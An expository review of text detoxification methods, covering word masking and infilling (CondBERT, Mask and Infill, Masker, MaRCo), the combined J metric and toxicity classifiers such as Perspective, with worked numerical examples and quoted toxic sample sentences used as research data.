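# Rewriting toxic text by masking, reconstruction and paraphrase, and what a toxicity score cannot represent

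## The task and the tools it uses

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of a toxic text, roughly one that is rude or abusive, so that it is no longer toxic but keeps the rest of its meaning and reads naturally. It is a branch of text style transfer, which Toshevska and Gievska (2021), in *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning*, define as rewriting a sentence in a new style while preserving its content. Other branches turn informal English into formal English, or Shakespeare's lines into modern ones. Detoxification researchers likewise treat rudeness as a style that a writer could drop and still make the point.

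In *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko (2024) aim for a rewrite that is neutral in register, keeps as much of the meaningful content as possible, and is at least as fluent as the input. In *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021) tried several systems on the sentence "this whole article is bullshit". A person might soften it to "this whole article is wrong", which drops the obscenity and keeps the criticism. One of the systems, a 2019 model called Mask&Infill, produced "this whole article is compelling", which is polite and grammatical but reverses the meaning.

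Even the good rewrite loses some of the writer's anger, because the swearing conveyed it. Dale and colleagues allow for this in their formal definition. A classifier must label the output neutral, but its similarity to the original and its fluency need only reach minimum levels, which the developer sets to suit the application.

The aims can also conflict. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, showed 31 people two rewrites of each of 60 English texts. The same model produced both rewrites, but one set of instructions told it to change only the harmful words and the other let it rewrite the whole sentence freely. The most common reason given for preferring the narrow edit was that it avoided needless changes (41.7% of those judgments). The most common reason given for preferring the free rewrite was that the narrow edit left too much harm in place (36.0%).

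For some sentences no rewrite meets all three aims, because the insult is the whole message. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*. They encountered it while collecting French sentences for a competition between detoxification systems, when they used a large language model to check whether each toxic sentence could have a neutral version. Among sentences from Reddit, about half of the most toxic and 22% of the moderately toxic failed this check.

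### Rewriting, blocking, filtering and steering

Most other responses to toxic text don't try to save the message. The simplest is to block it. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how the comment platform Talk leaves any rewriting to the commenter. If a comment scores above a toxicity threshold (0.8 by default), Talk warns the commenter and lets them revise it. If the revision still scores too high, Talk withholds it until a moderator decides.

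Filtering acts much earlier, on a language model's training text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) removed documents from C4, a large training corpus, whenever their toxicity score exceeded a limit. A limit of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, and 0.05 left only 22%. This also discarded the non-toxic text in the removed documents. The pipeline in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) avoids that loss by rewriting toxic training texts instead of filtering them out.

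Steering happens while a language model is producing text. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, estimate how small changes to a prompt's numerical representation would alter the toxicity of the continuation, then shift the representation in the direction that lowers toxicity. The output doesn't have to match the meaning of a finished sentence, so the model can continue the prompt with something quite different. Dale and colleagues distinguish steering from detoxification on this basis, although they borrow a steering technique for one of their rewriting methods.

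Rewriting can also be applied to a chatbot's answers. A classifier scores each draft, and if the score is too high, a rewriting model replaces the draft with a civil version before the user sees anything. Dale and colleagues proposed this use in 2021. For messages written by people, they wanted the software only to suggest an edit, since changing someone's words without consent comes close to censorship. The university chatbot in *Carolina Guide* (2026) has a component that checks each draft before it is sent, corrects minor violations and rejects drafts with major ones, though its rules concern institutional policy rather than toxicity.

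There is some direct evidence that models can rewrite machine-generated toxicity. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used a language model to rewrite toxic output as training data, and only 0.01% of the set built from 20,000 samples still counted as toxic. But researchers train and test detoxification systems mostly on comments and posts written by people, and those results may not hold for a chatbot's drafts.

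### The toxicity classifier

Blocking, filtering, steering and rewriting all require telling toxic text from other text. A toxicity classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a score, usually from 0 to 1, for how toxic it is. Developers collect comments, ask people to label each one, and train the model to match the labels as closely as possible. The labels can be fractions instead of a yes or no. One classifier in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* was trained to predict the fraction of annotators who had rated a comment toxic. To turn a score into a decision, a developer picks a threshold, as Talk does.

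The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free service that Google and its unit Jigsaw launched in 2017 and announced in *When computers learn to swear*. Publishers send it a comment and get a score back. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion" (Perspective API, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). Critics dispute that wording, but it has been very influential. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Its last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

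### Training data and language models

A rewriting model also needs examples to learn from. Parallel data pair a toxic sentence with a non-toxic version of it. TextDetox, a research initiative that collects such pairs in 15 languages, illustrates the task by matching "What the hell are you doing, you absolute idiot? Get out of my sight!" with "What are you doing? Please leave." Somebody has to write the non-toxic half of every pair, which Toshevska and Gievska say is why parallel datasets are scarce.

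Non-parallel data contain toxic and non-toxic sentences with no links between them. They are easy to collect from any set of labelled comments. Dale and colleagues ran a classifier over Jigsaw's comments, found 154,771 toxic sentences, and drew the same number of non-toxic ones at random. A model can learn from such data what toxic language looks like in general, but the data contain no examples of how a particular toxic sentence should be rewritten. Unsupervised methods, which learn without paired sentences, therefore had to find another way to turn a toxic sentence into a non-toxic one.

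That route usually runs through a language model, which assigns probabilities to tokens (words or parts of words). Given the opening "this whole article is", a model that predicts the next token computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit. Logits can be negative or positive and of any size, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If z(w) is the logit of token w, its probability is

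p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary held only three words, "bullshit", "wrong" and "long", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "bullshit" lowers its probability to 21% and raises that of "wrong" to 58% and that of "long" to 21%. A developer can thus make a word less likely without forbidding it, and the other words gain probability in proportion to how likely they already were.

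Two kinds of language model matter most for rewriting. A masked language model fills gaps, so it suits methods that replace a few words and keep the rest of the sentence. BERT, the standard example, learned by predicting words hidden in ordinary text, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. An encoder-decoder writes a new sentence from an old one, so it suits methods that reword the whole sentence. The encoder converts the input into a numerical representation, and the decoder produces the output token by token, computing new logits each time from that representation and the tokens it has already produced. Machine translation systems have this design, and it produces a paraphraser when both the input and the output are in English.

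### One number for three aims

To compare methods, researchers score each rewrite on every aim. Style accuracy records whether a classifier finds the rewrite non-toxic, content similarity how close its meaning is to that of the input, and fluency how well it reads. How far these automatic scores agree with human readers is a separate matter. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, proposed combining them into a single number, J:

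J = (1/n) Σ (style accuracy × content similarity × fluency),

where the sum runs over the n sentences of the test set.

A rewrite with a style accuracy of 1, a content similarity of 0.7 and a fluency of 0.8 scores 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. An unchanged copy of the toxic input has perfect content similarity, but it scores 0 however fluent it is, because its style accuracy is 0. In the original version of J, style accuracy and fluency could only be 0 or 1. Later versions, including the one Dementieva and colleagues used for the 2025 competition, also allow any value in between.

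J multiplies the three scores for each sentence before averaging across sentences, and this order affects the result. A system that copies one toxic sentence unchanged and answers the next with an unrelated pleasantry would average 0.5 for style accuracy, 0.5 for similarity and 1 for fluency. Multiplying those averages gives 0.25 even though neither output is useful, while J is 0. Krishna and colleagues built a system like this for changing a sentence's formality, which either copied its input or returned a random sentence in the target style. It scored 58.9 out of 100 on a measure that averaged first, slightly ahead of two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5. On J it scored 7.3, while the other two scored 20.0 and 18.6.

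Adding the scores would be worse than multiplying them. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, points out that in a weighted sum a high score for politeness can make up for lost meaning, so a model can appear to succeed by changing the subject. Wang ranks candidate rewrites with weights of 0.55 for non-toxicity, 0.30 for similarity and 0.15 for fluency, but only after discarding those that fall below a minimum for similarity or fluency. Without the minimum, a fluent and harmless sentence about something else would get 0.70, while its J would be 0 because J multiplies the scores.

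An unchanged copy scores zero only if the classifier labels the input as toxic. When Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko scored unchanged copies for *MultiParaDetox*, J was 0.247 in Russian, 0.195 in Spanish and 0.053 in Ukrainian, because the classifiers had labelled some of the toxic inputs as neutral.

### What counts as toxic

A blind spot of that kind can affect the rewriting as well as the grading. Dale and colleagues define toxicity as the label that a classifier returns. They trained two classifiers on separate parts of about 2 million comments from Jigsaw's datasets, one to choose among candidate rewrites and the other to grade the results, so that no system is graded by the model that helped produce its output. But both sets of labels come from the same source, so a harm that those labels leave out will affect neither the choice nor the grade.

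Other methods take their signal for what counts as toxic from a list of rude words, a language model trained on toxic text, or the people who write the pairs in parallel data. A method can repair only the toxicity that its signal detects, which so far has mostly been open rudeness. The rules in PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024*, an earlier round of the same competition, limited the task to obscene and rude vocabulary with some neutral content around it, and excluded sarcasm and passive aggression. *MultiParaDetox* made the same choice because, when the message itself is toxic, a paraphrase can hardly remove the toxicity without changing the message.

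A sentence that calls a trans woman "he", or calmly describes an ethnic group as less capable than others, may contain no rude words. If a toxicity score cannot represent harms like these, a rewriting method that relies on the score will leave them unchanged.

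## Masking and replacing words by their individual toxicity

Without paired examples, the simplest way to detoxify a sentence is to find the toxic words, change them and leave the rest alone. According to *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024), such methods choose the toxic words, mask them and then modify them, usually by having a language model fill the gaps. The methods differ in how they choose the words and which model fills the gaps.

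### Methods borrowed from sentiment

The approach began with reviews. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, turned negative reviews into positive ones and the reverse, using reviews with sentiment labels but no pairs. They observed that a few phrases often carry the sentiment, and they found these phrases by counting. The score of a phrase u as a marker of negative sentiment is

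s(u) = (count of u in negative reviews + λ) / (count of u in positive reviews + λ).

Li and colleagues set λ to 1, which keeps rare phrases from getting extreme scores. A phrase that occurs 40 times in negative reviews and once in positive ones scores 41/2 = 20.5, while one that occurs once in negative reviews and never in positive ones scores 2. For Yelp reviews, a phrase of up to four words counted as a marker if it scored above 15.

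To rewrite a review, the system first deletes the sentiment markers, so "The chicken was delicious" becomes "The chicken was". It then searches reviews of the opposite sentiment for one whose remaining words are similar. Finally, a neural network combines the original's remaining words with the markers from the retrieved review, which might give "The chicken was bland". The search helps find markers that fit the subject, since "rude" is also negative but doesn't suit chicken. The network learns without paired examples of original and rewritten reviews, by reconstructing ordinary reviews from their remaining words and slightly altered markers.

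Crowdworkers rated each output for grammar, content and the new style. Averaged over three datasets, 34% of the best system's outputs scored at least 4 out of 5 on all three criteria, compared with 12% for the best earlier system. Li and colleagues also compared their markers with human rewrites. On Yelp, people changed 72% of the words the method had classed as markers and kept 61% of those it had classed as content. Most of the content words they changed were unimportant, such as "whole" in "whole experience". The division into markers and content was therefore a fair approximation for sentiment, though Li and colleagues acknowledged that other styles may not separate from content as cleanly.

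Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mask and Infill*, kept the counting but used BERT to fill the gaps. Counting had produced some false markers, such as "he did a", which scored 26.0 as a sign of a positive Yelp review. Wu and colleagues therefore multiplied each phrase's score by the probability that a sentiment classifier assigned to it. If this method found no markers, or left fewer than five tokens of content, they instead masked the words with above-average weight in the classifier. They trained BERT to restore masked words in reviews using the surrounding words and the review's true sentiment label. To rewrite a review, they switched the label to the desired sentiment.

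With the label alone, only 43.5% of the rewritten Yelp reviews had the target sentiment, presumably because the surrounding words influenced BERT more than the label did. When Wu and colleagues added a training penalty for outputs that a classifier did not assign to the target sentiment, the figure rose to 97.3%.

Both methods change the claim on purpose. Turning "the worst game" into "the best game" is the goal of sentiment transfer, but detoxification should keep the original claim. Mask and Infill performed poorly when Dale and colleagues applied it to toxic comments. Of the 15 sample outputs they list in an appendix, 14 contain the word "compelling", as in "can someone please fix that compelling ?" and "i was such an compelling". They suspect that the model had learned to treat such words as markers of non-toxic style.

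Some words strongly indicate that a sentence is toxic, but no word strongly indicates that it is not. Sentiment is different because both positive and negative sentences have characteristic words. A model instructed to write in a non-toxic style therefore has no distinctive vocabulary to use, and it may choose any word that was somewhat more common in the non-toxic training sentences.

### A list of forbidden words

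Tran, Zhang and Soleymani designed a system for this one-sided problem in *Towards A Friendly Online Community* (2020). They compiled a list of 1,580 forbidden words and labelled a sentence offensive if it contained any of them. They collected 350,000 offensive and 7 million inoffensive sentences from two political forums on Reddit.

Their system uses the grammatical structures of inoffensive sentences as templates. It labels each word of the input with its part of speech, gives forbidden words a special label, and retrieves the ten most similar label sequences from the inoffensive sentences. It then places the input's words in template slots with matching labels, trying every arrangement. RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT, fills the remaining slots with the most probable words that are not forbidden. The system puts the original sentence before the template in RoBERTa's input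 so that the sentence's meaning can influence the choice of words.

The results are often clumsy, so a small encoder-decoder smooths them. To train it, Tran and colleagues put 60,000 inoffensive sentences through the same process, which yielded 780,000 pairs, each containing a scrambled sentence and its original. The system then discards any candidate that still contains a forbidden word and picks the one with the best combined score for fluency and overlap with the input.

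Three judges rated the outputs for 100 offensive sentences. A rewrite succeeded if it contained no forbidden word and averaged at least 4 out of 5 for both content and grammar. The full system succeeded on 46% of the sentences, compared with 40% without the smoothing step and 18% for Mask and Infill. Some of its outputs still changed who or what the sentence was about. "I have no sympathy for that bitch and i never will" became "i have no sympathy for you and will never", which turns the hostility on the reader. For the same input, Mask and Infill kept the insult but reversed the claim, producing "i have tremendous sympathy for that bitch and i always will".

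Tran and colleagues also tried simply deleting the forbidden words. This preserved far more of the original wording than the full system did, but damaged the grammar. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. Average perplexity was 458 for the original sentences, 449 for the full system's rewrites and 1,260 after deletion. The judges did not rate the sentences with words deleted, so it is unclear how much better people would find the full system's rewrites.

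Deletion also scored 100% for removing offensiveness, but only because Tran and colleagues defined offensiveness by the list. In *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021) graded deletion with a classifier instead, and only 27% of the results counted as non-toxic. They point out that no list includes every rude word and that new ones keep appearing, sometimes with added prefixes and suffixes. The rude word also isn't always the main problem. One commenter threatened to "fucking kill her with a stick" if their daughter went out in certain clothes, and deletion removed the obscenity but not the threat.

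### Testing each word with a classifier

A classifier can replace the list. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, mask one word at a time and measure how far the toxicity score falls. They keep the mask that lowers the score most, repeat the process on the masked sentence, and stop when the score drops below 0.25. The method is greedy because it makes the best choice in each round without considering later rounds.

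Wang and colleagues give the example "another stupid hateful story by a clueless writer". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores 0.95, and that masking "stupid" would lower the score to 0.70, masking "hateful" to 0.80, and masking any other word to no less than 0.85. The method masks "stupid" first. If masking "hateful" in the next round brings the score to 0.20, the method stops there. In the masked version they report, only those two words are missing, and "clueless" remains.

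This procedure needs no list, and it takes context into account because the classifier scores the whole sentence each time. It is slower, however, since masking three words of a 20-word sentence takes 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 runs of the classifier. The classifier's errors also become masking errors. For example, toxicity classifiers often give a sentence a higher score merely because it mentions a minority group, so the method could mask the group's name. To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues used a classifier trained on data that balanced toxic mentions of such groups with non-toxic ones.

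The method can also leave rude words behind. In "your defense of trump is simply pathetic really pathetic", it masked only the first "pathetic". In "but hillary's a liar", it masked "liar", and only a politer way of calling her dishonest could replace that word and lower the toxicity while keeping the claim. Wang and colleagues never filled the gaps. They used the pairs of original and masked sentences to look for a pattern in BERT's internal representations that corresponds to toxicity. Their results therefore concern which words to remove, and leave open the harder problem of replacing them.

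### How CondBERT works

CondBERT, one of the two systems that Dale and colleagues introduced in 2021, chooses words by a simpler method and takes more care over the replacements. It starts by giving every word a toxicity score. The scores come from a bag-of-words logistic classifier, which ignores word order and adds up a weight for each word in the sentence:

p(toxic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w(i)))),

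where w(i) is the weight of word i and b is a constant. Training on sentences labelled toxic or neutral sets the weights, and the words with the highest weights are usually rude. Dale and colleagues normalise the weights and use them as scores, so nobody has to compile a list.

CondBERT then replaces every word whose score is above a threshold t, which depends on the sentence:

t = max(0.2, highest word score / 2).

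If the words of a sentence score 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, the threshold t is 0.45 and CondBERT replaces the first two. The word scoring 0.3 stays because a much ruder word has raised the threshold. In a sentence where 0.3 was the highest score, t would be 0.2 and CondBERT would replace that word. Raising the threshold with the highest score keeps CondBERT from replacing too much of a very rude sentence, and the minimum of 0.2 keeps it from replacing ordinary words in a mild one. If no word scores above 0.2, CondBERT changes nothing, even if the sentence as a whole is very insulting.

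BERT proposes replacements for each chosen word. Mask and Infill hides the word first, so BERT's proposals depend only on the rest of the sentence. CondBERT leaves the original word in BERT's input so that its meaning can influence the proposals.

A rude word in a rude sentence tends to suggest more rude words. Dale and colleagues found that BERT often proposed toxic replacements even with a label asking for neutral ones. They used the weights of a toxicity classifier to score every token in BERT's vocabulary, and lowered the probability of each token with a positive toxicity score. With this penalty, BERT needed no further training on toxic and neutral text.

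CondBERT can also replace one word with several tokens. In Dale and colleagues' example, "they are all commies who hate the USA", the candidates for replacing "hate" include "love", "live in" and "disagree with". Only "disagree with" comes close to the original meaning, and a system limited to single-word replacements could not produce it. CondBERT builds such phrases token by token, keeping several promising beginnings at each step. It scores each phrase by the harmonic mean of its tokens' probabilities, so a single implausible token lowers the score sharply. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.35 but a harmonic mean of about 0.17, so that phrase would score lower than one with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.3.

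The last step reorders the candidates by how close their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) are to the original word's. This should favour "disagree with" over "live in".

### Which steps mattered

Dale and colleagues tested what each step contributed by removing the steps one at a time and scoring the results on toxic comments from Jigsaw's data.

| Version of CondBERT | Style accuracy | Content similarity | Fluency | J |
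|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Original words hidden from BERT | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| No reordering by similarity | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| No replacement by several tokens | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| No penalty on toxic candidates | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The penalty mattered most. Without it, BERT's proposals fitted the sentence well but were often still toxic. Limiting replacements to one token mainly hurt fluency. The two steps meant to preserve meaning made no difference to J. Leaving the original word visible raised similarity somewhat but lowered other scores by about as much, and reordering by similarity had almost no effect on any score. In their main comparison with other systems, Dale and colleagues report scores for CondBERT that match those of the version that hides the original word.

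Human raters also found that CondBERT failed most often at preserving meaning. Three annotators rated each rewrite, and only 14% of CondBERT's rewrites got full marks from all of them for style, content and fluency. Dale and colleagues estimated that fewer than 40% preserved the meaning. They judged the system not mature enough to run unsupervised on texts where meaning matters.

### Why the approach suits profanity

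Dale and colleagues give two reasons why replacing words can work. Rude and obscene words carry most of the toxic style, so their presence is a strong sign that a sentence is toxic, and these words also have neutral synonyms. Together, these amount to a lexical-marker assumption that toxicity lies in particular words and that each has a polite synonym.

Much swearing fits this assumption. CondBERT changed "can someone please fix that crap ?" to "can someone please fix that stuff ?", which loses only the vulgarity. It also changed "your attitude is shit" to "your attitude is completely wrong", which keeps the criticism because the obscenity expressed little more than strong disapproval.

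When the offensive word has no neutral synonym, replacing it changes the meaning. CondBERT replaced "selfish" with "misunderstood", "racists" with "politicians", "asskissers" with "honest people", and "to troll and harass" with "to try out and help". In a full sentence, "your statements show me how ignorant you are" became "your statements show me how very wronged you are". The rewrites are fluent and contain no insult, but the writer's accusation has disappeared or turned into sympathy. The word "racists" isn't obscene but accuses people of something, so removing the accusation removes the content.

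Opposites are a particular danger because they fit the same masked positions. Li and colleagues relied on this to change sentiment, noting that "love" and "don't like" appear in similar contexts and can usually be swapped. Language models learn embeddings from words' contexts, so opposites can have similar embeddings. This may be why reordering by similarity did so little for CondBERT.

A word with several meanings also gets the same score whichever one is intended. When a British commenter suggested that someone "smoke a fag", meaning a cigarette, CondBERT treated the word as a slur and produced "smoke a great deal".

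### When no single word is toxic

The other half of the assumption fails when a comment is toxic but no particular words in it are. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) used about 11,000 online comments that at least half of an earlier group of raters had called toxic. They asked three new annotators per comment to highlight the toxic parts. In about 5,000 comments, no two annotators highlighted the same part. One of these comments, which complains about "all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture", is hostile to a group of people but uses only ordinary words.

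The figure of 5,000 overstates how often a toxic comment has no identifiable toxic part, because annotators often disagree about whether a comment is toxic at all. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed 87 of the comments to five annotators each, a majority called only 51 of them toxic. Where annotators agreed on a toxic part, it usually covered less than a fifth of the comment. This supports editing these comments word by word, since most of the text can stay as it is.

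Finding the right words still requires context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested a look-up method that flagged every word found in a highlighted passage of the training data. It reached an F1 score of 41, where 100 would mean perfect agreement with the annotators. A version of BERT trained to label words in context reached 63. A second look-up method, using words from a separate collection of hate speech, reached 11, barely better than random guessing, which scored 7.

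*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) tested detectors on a different kind of text from their training data. Language models, which use context, found fewer of the openly toxic words than word lists did, and they sometimes marked the target of an insult as part of the insult. A rewriting system that marked targets this way would replace the name of the person or group under attack.

Dementieva and colleagues adapted CondBERT to Russian and saw both kinds of failure. The best version made 66% of sentences non-toxic, far more than deletion did, but some of its outputs were broken. A comment telling someone, in cruder words, that they were being added to a list of idiots became "I'm adding you to the list of to". They concluded that some texts need only deletion, others a synonym, and others a complete rewording, so a good system would choose among these strategies for each sentence.

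Later systems still use word lists, but in a smaller role. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), an entry in that year's competition, uses a multilingual list to put tags around toxic words. An encoder-decoder trained on paired sentences then rewrites the text, with an instruction to focus on the tagged words. The model can also change words that are not on the list.

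## Masking and replacing words where two language models disagree

CondBERT gives each word one fixed toxicity score, so it misses words that are usually harmless but sometimes insulting. Another method trains one language model on toxic text and another on non-toxic text, then masks the words where their predictions differ. Both models use the surrounding words, so the same word can be masked in one sentence and kept in another.

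### Masker

Malmi, Severyn and Rothe (2020), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer with Padded Masked Language Models*, built a system called Masker on this idea. It needs sentences in the original style (the source) and in the desired style (the target), but they don't have to be paired. The design has a separate masked language model for each style, but Malmi and colleagues trained a single BERT with a switchable style label, much as Wu and colleagues had done for Mask and Infill.

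Masker considers every span of up to four tokens in a sentence. It hides the span, finds the most probable replacement in the target style, and calculates

score = [T(replacement) − T(original)] − max(0, S(replacement) − S(original)),

where T and S are the probabilities that the model gives to the words in the target and source styles. Masker then edits the span with the highest score.

The first part is large when the original words are improbable in the target style and the model gives some replacement a high probability. A phone number in a restaurant review is improbable, but so is any particular replacement, so Masker doesn't change it.

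The second part penalises edits that have nothing to do with style. Malmi and colleagues illustrate this with the task of joining two sentences, "Marie Curie was born in Poland. She died in the France." Deleting the mistaken "the" scores 0.504 on the first part, and replacing the full stop and "She" with "and" scores 0.488. Without the second part, Masker would correct the grammar and leave the sentences separate. But deleting "the" also produces a gain of 0.394 under the source-style model, and subtracting this lowers the edit's score to 0.110. Adding "and" produces no such gain, so that edit keeps its score of 0.488 and Masker chooses it.

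BERT normally fills each blank with exactly one token, so a system has to set the length of a replacement before choosing the words. Masker always inserts four blanks and trains BERT to fill any spare ones with a padding symbol, which is then discarded. If BERT fills all four with padding, the masked text is deleted. But BERT predicts each blank independently, and when Malmi and colleagues tried eight blanks, the results were less grammatical.

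Masker was tested on joining sentences and on changing the sentiment of Yelp reviews, but not on toxic text. When joining sentences, 12.65% of its outputs matched the reference exactly, about the same as for a supervised system trained on 450 pairs. Without the second part of the score, the figure was 2.14%. On Yelp, only 40.9% of the outputs had the desired sentiment, according to a classifier. Masker edits one span per sentence, which is too little for many reviews. In one review, it changed "average" service to "good" but left the complaint about "poor food and drink". A comment with several insults would cause the same problem.

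### How MaRCo chooses the words to mask

Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, used disagreement between models to detoxify text. Their system, MaRCo (Mask and Replace with Context), can change any number of words in a sentence. It consists of three versions of BART, an encoder-decoder that learned to restore damaged text. The base model is BART as published. The expert was trained further on 1 million comments that no annotator had called toxic, and the anti-expert on 100,000 that more than half of the annotators had called toxic. All of these comments come from Jigsaw's data, and people wrote them under news articles.

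MaRCo hides one token of the sentence at a time. The expert and the anti-expert each calculate a probability for every word that could fill the gap, which gives two distributions, P⁺ and P⁻. The distance between them is

d = ½ KL(P⁺‖P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻‖P⁺),

where KL(A‖B) = Σ A(x) ln(A(x)/B(x)), summed over the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when A and B are identical and becomes large when B gives very little probability to words that are likely under A.

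Suppose that the vocabulary held only the words "mistaken" and "stupid", and that MaRCo has hidden the last word of "this idea is stupid". The expert gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the anti-expert gives them 0.5 each. Then

KL(P⁺‖P⁻) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37
KL(P⁻‖P⁺) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

and d is their average, about 0.44.

MaRCo divides each token's distance by the mean distance for the sentence and masks every token whose result is above 1.2. If the distances for "this", "idea", "is" and the last word were 0.10, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.44, the mean would be 0.18. The result for the last word would be 0.44/0.18 ≈ 2.4, so MaRCo would mask it. The next highest result would be 0.7, for "idea", so MaRCo would mask no other word.

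Hallinan and colleagues call their distance the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the formula they print is a different measure. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which here is (0.7, 0.3), and gives about 0.10. It cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the printed formula has no upper limit. Dividing by the mean cancels a difference in scale, but it does not make up for the missing limit. With the printed formula, one extreme disagreement can raise the mean so far that other suspect words fall below the threshold. The choice may matter little in practice, since *Detoxification for LLM*, which also compares a toxic model with another model during rewriting, reports similar results with several measures of distance.

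MaRCo hides the word at each position before computing the distance, so the distance doesn't depend on that word. The last word of "this idea is brilliant" would also get a distance of 0.44. MaRCo finds places where toxic and non-toxic comments tend to differ, and the word in such a place may be polite. The threshold is relative to the rest of the sentence, so MaRCo will usually mask something even in a harmless sentence. Unlike CondBERT, it has no minimum score to protect mild words, so it relies on its second step to put harmless words back.

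### How MaRCo fills the gaps

In the second step all three models produce the new sentence together, one token at a time. The base model receives the original sentence and tends to copy it. The expert and the anti-expert receive the masked version. MaRCo combines their logits:

p = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻),

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and the weights α₁ and α₂ set how strongly the last two influence the result.

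Adding logits multiplies odds. In the two-word example, suppose the base model, with "stupid" in its input, gives odds of 1 to 19 for "mistaken" against "stupid". The expert's odds are 9 to 1, and the anti-expert's are even, which changes nothing. If both weights are 1, the combined odds are 9 to 19, so "mistaken" has a probability of 32% and "stupid" stays in the sentence. Doubling the expert's weight squares its odds, which makes the combined odds 81 to 19. "Mistaken" then has a probability of 81% and replaces "stupid".

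The anti-expert can also change which word is more likely. If both weights stay at 1 but the anti-expert gives "stupid" odds of 7 to 3 over "mistaken", subtracting its logits multiplies the odds of "mistaken" by 7/3. The combined odds are then 63 to 57 in favour of "mistaken", a probability of 52.5%.

If the hidden word had been "brilliant", the base model would give a high probability to copying it, and the expert would probably not lower that probability much. The word would then return to the sentence. MaRCo can therefore mask many words and still change few of them.

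For their first test set, Hallinan and colleagues list weights of 1.5 for the expert and 4.25 for the anti-expert, but *XDetox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which reused MaRCo's trained models, lists them the other way round. The *XDetox* version is almost certainly the one that produced the results. Where MaRCo has masked nothing, all three models should agree on copying the word. Suppose each gives that word a logit 10 higher than any alternative. With Hallinan and colleagues' weights, the word's combined lead would be 10 + 15 − 42.5 = −17.5, so MaRCo would reject a word that all three models favour. With the *XDetox* weights, the lead would be 10 + 42.5 − 15 = 37.5, so MaRCo would keep the word.

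### Tests on subtle insults

Hallinan and colleagues tested whether MaRCo could handle prejudice expressed without swearing, using three collections of English text that contain a good deal of it. The first consists of remarks people posted on Microaggressions.com, a blog about everyday slights. The second is the part of Social Bias Frames, a dataset of biased posts, that comes from a Reddit forum about microaggressions. The third, DynaHate, contains hateful sentences that annotators wrote to get past a hate-speech classifier.

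They compared MaRCo with two systems by Dale and colleagues, CondBERT and ParaGeDi. ParaGeDi rewords the whole sentence while steering away from toxic words. The table gives the average Perspective scores on the test sets.

| Test set | Sentences | Before rewriting | CondBERT | ParaGeDi | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions.com | 298 | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
| Social Bias Frames | 114 | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
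| DynaHate | 2,011 | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.323 | 0.277 |

MaRCo has the lowest score in every row, but its lead over CondBERT is tiny in the first two. Before rewriting, the microaggressions averaged only 0.27, far below Talk's default warning threshold of 0.8. People had posted these remarks because they found them demeaning, but Perspective mostly rated them as unlikely to be toxic. The fall to 0.14 is weak evidence that MaRCo repaired the harm, because the score barely reflected that harm to begin with.

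The choice of settings also favoured MaRCo in the comparison. Hallinan and colleagues tried 648 combinations of settings for MaRCo on each of the two smaller collections and kept whichever did best on the automatic scores. They tried only two settings for CondBERT, and they switched off the part of ParaGeDi that generates several candidates and chooses among them. When Lee and colleagues ran ParaGeDi with its original settings, its toxicity score on DynaHate was 0.209, well below MaRCo's 0.261 in the same test, and the two were level on Social Bias Frames. However, ParaGeDi kept much less of the original wording.

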